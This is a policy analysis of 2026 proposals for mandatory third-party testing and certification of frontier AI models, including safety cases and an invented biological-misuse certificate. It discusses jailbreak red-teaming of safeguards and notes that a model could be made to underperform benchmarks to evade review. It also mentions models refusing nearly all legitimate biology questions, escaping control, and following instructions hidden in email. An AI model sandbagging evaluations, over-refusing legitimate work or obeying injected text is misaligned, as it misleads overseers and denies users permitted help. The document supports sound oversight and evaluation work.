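None of these governments publishes how many frontier models passed and how many failed. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations can't be turned into a pass rate, because CAISI does not set a pass mark. Its list of NIST publications includes assessments of individual models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but no overall tally. Under the EU's rules, providers send their reports to the AI Office, which doesn't have to publish a count.

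China comes closest. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing, and reported a total of 302 by the end of 2024. It does not publish lists of those that failed, withdrew or passed only after several attempts. Without these lists, nobody outside the government can tell whether the assessment stops many unsafe services or accepts almost every applicant.

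## Proposals for mandatory certification and the objections to them

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three AI companies, two members of Congress and a think tank put forward plans for independent testing of frontier models. None has become US law, though IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in September that senators were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. All the plans would have someone other than the developer test the most capable models, but they differ on whether a bad result should stop a release.

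On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for mandatory government evaluation without a government veto. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released eight days later, lists several ways to block or deter dangerous releases. Writing in the *Financial Times* on July 1, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum. Two weeks later, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded standards body. In late July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, argued that a model that fails its review should stay off the market.

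| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Tester | Standard | Power to block a release | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | "The most capable" models; no threshold given | CAISI | None; CAISI describes the risk and recommends changes | None | Set by law, length not given; the developer may release if CAISI misses it |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers of models above 10^25 training operations, with yearly AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | A qualified independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | No significant risk of catastrophic harm once safeguards are counted | Offered as a set of options | Evaluator at work within six months of the law; company risk reports every six months |
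| Altman's forum | Countries and companies that join | The forum's experts | Still to be agreed | Loss of access to the technology | None given |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A pass on its tests; no mark given | Yes, once review becomes mandatory | Up to 30 days before release |
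| FRONTIER Act | For outside assessment, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed private evaluators | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce | A report at least every six months |
| Third Way's memo | Frontier models, defined by training and capability | CAISI or licensed private evaluators | Whether the model is safe to release | Yes | Before release; length not given |

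Small differences in coverage rules could matter a great deal. The FRONTIER Act requires an outside assessment only when a company exceeds both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a company that gave its models away could spend $20 billion on them and never need one. Anthropic's proposal would cover that company because exceeding either threshold is enough. Hassabis's proposal to use benchmark scores would also cover a powerful model trained cheaply, but a developer could avoid review by making its model underperform. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he predicts that companies will want the "frontier" label for its prestige, but that seems less likely once the label brings a test that can keep a model off the market.

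### How the slogans compare with the texts

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three of the plans to existing regulators. Anthropic's Amodei wants a Federal Aviation Administration for AI. Hassabis wants an equivalent of FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Altman wants something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

According to Axios, Amodei's agency would have the power to block releases "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework is much looser and lets policymakers begin with a lighter approach and revisit the choice later. Under its strongest option, an agency that finds a violation could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Violations include a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator and a finding that the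 developer's models pose a significant catastrophic risk as deployed. The framework does not require developers to get approval before each release, and one of its suggested safeguards would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Hassabis's plan is closer to certification, because frontier models would eventually have to pass the body's tests before entering the US market. Review would start out voluntary and become mandatory once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or on what evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House is reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. The Council considers such a body reasonable, but argues that choosing the type of institution was never the hard part.

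Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that AI executives discussed Sam Altman's proposed international forum with heads of state at the G7 summit in June. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine a nuclear enrichment plant, while outsiders can see very little of how a company trains a model in a data centre. Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

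OpenAI's proposal would require frontier models to be evaluated but not to pass. Khan (2026), in a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that is also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the evaluation to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. A developer could receive a serious warning from CAISI, publish it with a reply, and release the model anyway. If CAISI ran out of time, which would be most likely when it was busiest, the developer could release the model without any evaluation. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. That would give developers a commercial reason to take part, though a system with a poor result would still qualify.

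OpenAI's position has since moved a little. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but doesn't propose giving a regulator a veto. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company wants the law to require an alignment evaluation before deployment. Lehane writes that OpenAI had already adopted such an evaluation for its internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

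In Third Way's memo, Sexton writes that the goal is not to give the government a standing veto, but also that a model that fails review should not reach the public. These statements are in tension because whoever decides whether a model passes has a veto, although Sexton would make it temporary and reversible and publish as much of the reasoning as possible.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires before a release

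Sexton's main criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it requires neither an evaluator nor the government to decide, before a release, whether to block the model. The bill's text supports this. A very large developer must hire a licensed evaluator to report on whether its safety framework, monitoring and repairs are adequate. The evaluator sets its own schedule but must report at least every six months. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months, so an evaluator could have reported just before the first and not again until after the last.

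Several provisions come close to what Sexton wants. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time. Evaluators would have seven days to report that new capabilities had overturned an earlier finding, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But unless someone notices a problem and chooses to act, the developer could go ahead.

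The threshold for an emergency order is also high. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An order also requires that the risk be present or impending. A model that added a steady 1% a year to the chance of such an incident might never meet that test.

The bill requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The developer must also publish the results of those assessments by the time of release. The decision stays with the developer, as under California's law, but with more outside scrutiny.

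### Pass marks and judgements of risk

None of the six plans sets a pass rate. Hassabis's plan refers to passing, which implies some kind of threshold, while the others either use a judgement of risk or do not specify a standard.

With a published pass mark, developers would know in advance what they have to achieve. Favouritism would also be harder, because an official who approved one company at 97% and rejected another at 98% would have to explain why. But developers can train their models to meet a pass mark, and a single mark doesn't reflect how serious each failure is.

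A judgement can consider factors that a success rate omits, such as how much an attacker gains and how quickly the developer would notice. It can also weigh the benefits of release, as the FRONTIER Act requires. Suppose an evaluator values a model's benefits at $50 billion a year and sees a one-in-1,000 chance that it will contribute to an attack costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model meets the standard. Another evaluator who puts the chance at one in 100 would expect a loss of $100 billion and conclude that the model fails. Red-teaming can't settle a disagreement about an event that rare. The comparison also leaves out who benefits, since customers and shareholders may receive most of the $50 billion while other people suffer the attack.

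The wording of the standard can also decide a case. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that other models could find the same software flaws. Under the FRONTIER Act, information does not count if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, but the company could still have argued that the bypass posed no catastrophic risk.

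The two approaches can be combined. A regulator could require a minimum test result, so that a system with a serious known weakness would fail whatever arguments were made for it, and then judge the remaining risk of the systems that pass.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. A regulator could ask developers for safety cases and have an independent evaluator try to refute them.

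Suppose a developer wants to show that its model adds at most 1% a year to the chance of a biological attack. It expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the model. It estimates that 5% of these will get past the classifiers, that account monitoring will miss 10% of those, and that 1% of the remaining attackers will build and use a weapon. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 0.05 attacks a year, or roughly a 5% chance. This is above the developer's target, so it improves its monitoring until it expects to miss only 2%, which lowers the chance to about 1%.

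An evaluator might object that the steps are not independent, because people skilled enough to jailbreak the model are probably also better than average at avoiding detection and at laboratory work. If monitoring misses 20% of these people and 5% of those it misses succeed, the average is one attack every two years, which is 50 times the developer's figure.

A red team can help estimate the 5% that get past the classifiers, but not the share of attackers who could build a weapon. The safety case shows that gap and lets the developer apply later evidence to the step it affects. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, for example, the 5% may rise to nearly 100%, and the developer can recalculate the total the same day. The weakness of safety cases is that the developer chooses which arguments and evidence to present. An evaluator therefore needs enough access to look for evidence against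 the case.

### A model certificate for biological misuse

The following certificate is for an invented model, Heron 2. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to justify its own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 2.0 in the developer's chat product, with listed versions of the system prompt, classifiers and account monitoring; excludes other companies' products and any release of the weights |
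| Risk | Substantial help in making a biological weapon |
| Threat model | People with some biology training, ordinary accounts, published jailbreaks and access to other public models; excludes government laboratories and the developer's staff |
| Tester | An evaluator that the regulator assigns and pays from a common fund |
| Attempt budget | 473 held-out goals, with 50 adaptive attempts at each; attackers may achieve at most one goal, and no universal jailbreak |
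| Judge validation | Biologists review every reply the judge flags; the judge must also catch at least 190 of 200 harmful replies hidden among the others |
| Effort by experts | Ten specialists with inside access spend 40 hours each and find no universal jailbreak |
| False refusals | At most 1% of ordinary conversations, and at most 10% of legitimate questions from biology students and researchers |
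| Residual risk | At most a 1% chance a year of an attack that the system made possible, with the safety case attached; a more determined expert team could probably break the safeguards |
| Events that trigger a retest | New weights or tools; any change that weakens the safeguards; a published universal jailbreak; evidence of real misuse; another company's release of a model that makes a combined attack easier |
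| Validity | Six months; the developer may strengthen a classifier at once, and the evaluator checks the change within two weeks |

The limit of one success in 473 comes from the longer of the two tests discussed earlier. Here the success rate is the share of goals that attackers achieve within 50 attempts, and the goals must be varied enough to be independent.

The test can produce as many as 23,650 replies. If biologists checked a random 1,000 that the judge had not flagged and found no harmful ones, 0.3% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful, or about 70 in the full set. Hiding known harmful replies among the others would check the judge more efficiently. The hidden replies should include some from earlier jailbreaks, which may look different from those of a model without safeguards.

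If the specialists find nothing in 400 hours, the average time to find a universal jailbreak is probably at least 133 hours, assuming a constant chance of success. This may be the most consequential number in the certificate. UK AISI often broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours, so a cyber certificate with the same requirement would have kept that model off the market. The requirement looks more achievable for biology. Testers spent over four times as long on the last of Anthropic's bounty systems and found only one serious flaw, though they did not have inside access.

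The limit on false refusals is also a real constraint. Fable 5 would probably have failed it, because at launch the model refused nearly all of the biology questions from Vals AI.

### Testing before the science is ready

Khan objects that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint depend on measurements that nobody yet knows how to make. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk". Such definitions can take years to settle. Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline.

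A regulator could respond by certifying only what testers can measure. Testers can check whether a jailbreak produced working attack code, but they have no comparable test for whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. Jailbreak certificates could therefore come years before certificates for loss of control. Lehane answers that the greater risk now is waiting too long. The Fable 5 case supports this to some extent, because even with no certification system, the government relied on immature science when it restricted a model without any agreed test.

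Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws before the federal system that replaces them is working. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it would immediately stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, but the first outside assessment could come two years later. The department would have 180 days to write the rules, developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator, and the evaluator's first report could take another six months.

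The companies would also help write the tests. Khan considers this the most lasting source of influence in OpenAI's plan, because the measurements determine what the law means in practice. Hassabis proposes that the standards body consult the companies at first and later write held-out tests without them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers that choose their own evaluators can look for a lenient one, a known problem with the Common Criteria. Sexton warns that AI evaluators who depend on developers' fees could become rubber stamps.

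The FRONTIER Act still lets the developer choose its evaluator, but only from licensed evaluators that have shown they are independent of the industry. The department must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the evaluator had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report what they find. The threat of revocation works only if somebody discovers the evaluator's mistake, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to check the findings. The bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection may attract more evaluators, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

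Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators. These measures would largely remove the incentive to please a particular client. An evaluator might still hope to work for a developer later, so Anthropic also suggests a waiting period before such moves. A regulator could also test evaluators by occasionally giving them a system with a known flaw and checking whether they find it.

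Khan would consider having the government do the testing itself. She compares the private-evaluator model to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. FedRAMP relies on accredited private assessors because there are too many services for officials to assess. That reason is weak for frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Government testers would also have easier access to classified information, but they would work for an administration that may have its own reasons to favour or punish a company.

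### Too few testers and too much delay

Khan argues that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI hardly exists yet. By a rough estimate, the number needed is probably modest. If five developers each released six covered models a year, and each model needed 400 hours of expert attacks in each of four risk areas, the work would take 48,000 hours, or about 27 people working full time for a year. Capability tests, grading and retests might multiply that several times. It would be harder to find people who understand both virology and jailbreaks, since many of them work for the developers. Khan expects regulators to hire from these companies and therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between the two. Sexton would give CAISI at least $100 million a year, several times its current budget.

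Delay is a drawback even when testers are available. Sexton notes that frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to decide. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A 30-day review would have taken more than a third of the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

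Testers could save time by starting before training ends, although they would have to repeat some tests on the final version. Sexton also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure, so that some benefits arrive during the review. If the agency misses its deadline, Khan would give it a limited extension rather than automatically permit release, as OpenAI proposes. An extension seems better for catastrophic risks, provided the law limits its length. Otherwise an understaffed agency could hold back a model indefinitely without ever finding it unsafe.

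### Small developers and open weights

The companies asking for regulation already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Next Web points out that large frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company might have to build a department to comply.

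Every plan that sets a threshold exempts companies well below the frontier, which answers part of the objection. But Khan notes that a startup would still have to pay for evaluation and audit when it tries to enter the frontier. A common fund with contributions based on revenue would help, because the startup would pay little for the same test.

Open-weight models are harder to certify because users can remove the safeguards, so an evaluator would have to test the model without them. A model that gave substantial help with biological weapons in that test could not pass, so certification would in effect ban the release of its weights. Lehane argues that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", while Hassabis would apply the same framework to open and closed models. These aims conflict once open models reach dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act extends emergency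 orders to modified versions of a model, but no order can recover copies that people have already downloaded.

### Political misuse

The power to block dangerous models can also be used to punish a company or help its rival. Sexton argues that the Fable 5 order made release decisions appear to depend on a company's relations with the White House.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to publish written reasons for a final order, with redactions. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill would also be the only legal route for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

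These protections have two gaps. Before a final order, the Secretary can issue a provisional one lasting up to 45 days, during which courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end without ordinary court review. The government could also give a different reason for acting, for example by arguing that export controls aimed at the "diversion risks" in Lutnick's June letter fall outside the bill.

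Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court before imposing a penalty, with temporary measures for emergencies. It also suggests requiring equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. A published standard and test record would make equal treatment much easier to enforce, because a company could show that a rival with the same results had received permission.

### False assurance

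Heron 2's certificate covers only biological misuse, but a hospital that buys the model may assume it is safe for hospital work. The model could still leak patients' records or follow instructions hidden in an email. Sexton stresses that calling a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact, and wants oversight to continue after release.

Clear labelling would reduce the misunderstanding. The certificate could name the risk in its title, list its exclusions on the first page and give an expiry date. Regulators could also ban developers from advertising a model simply as "certified".

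Anthropic argues that complying with a federal system should not protect a developer from liability under other laws, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection. But Khan points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't settle whether compliance would count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. If courts treated a certificate as strong evidence of care, a developer would have less reason to look for weaknesses that the official test missed.
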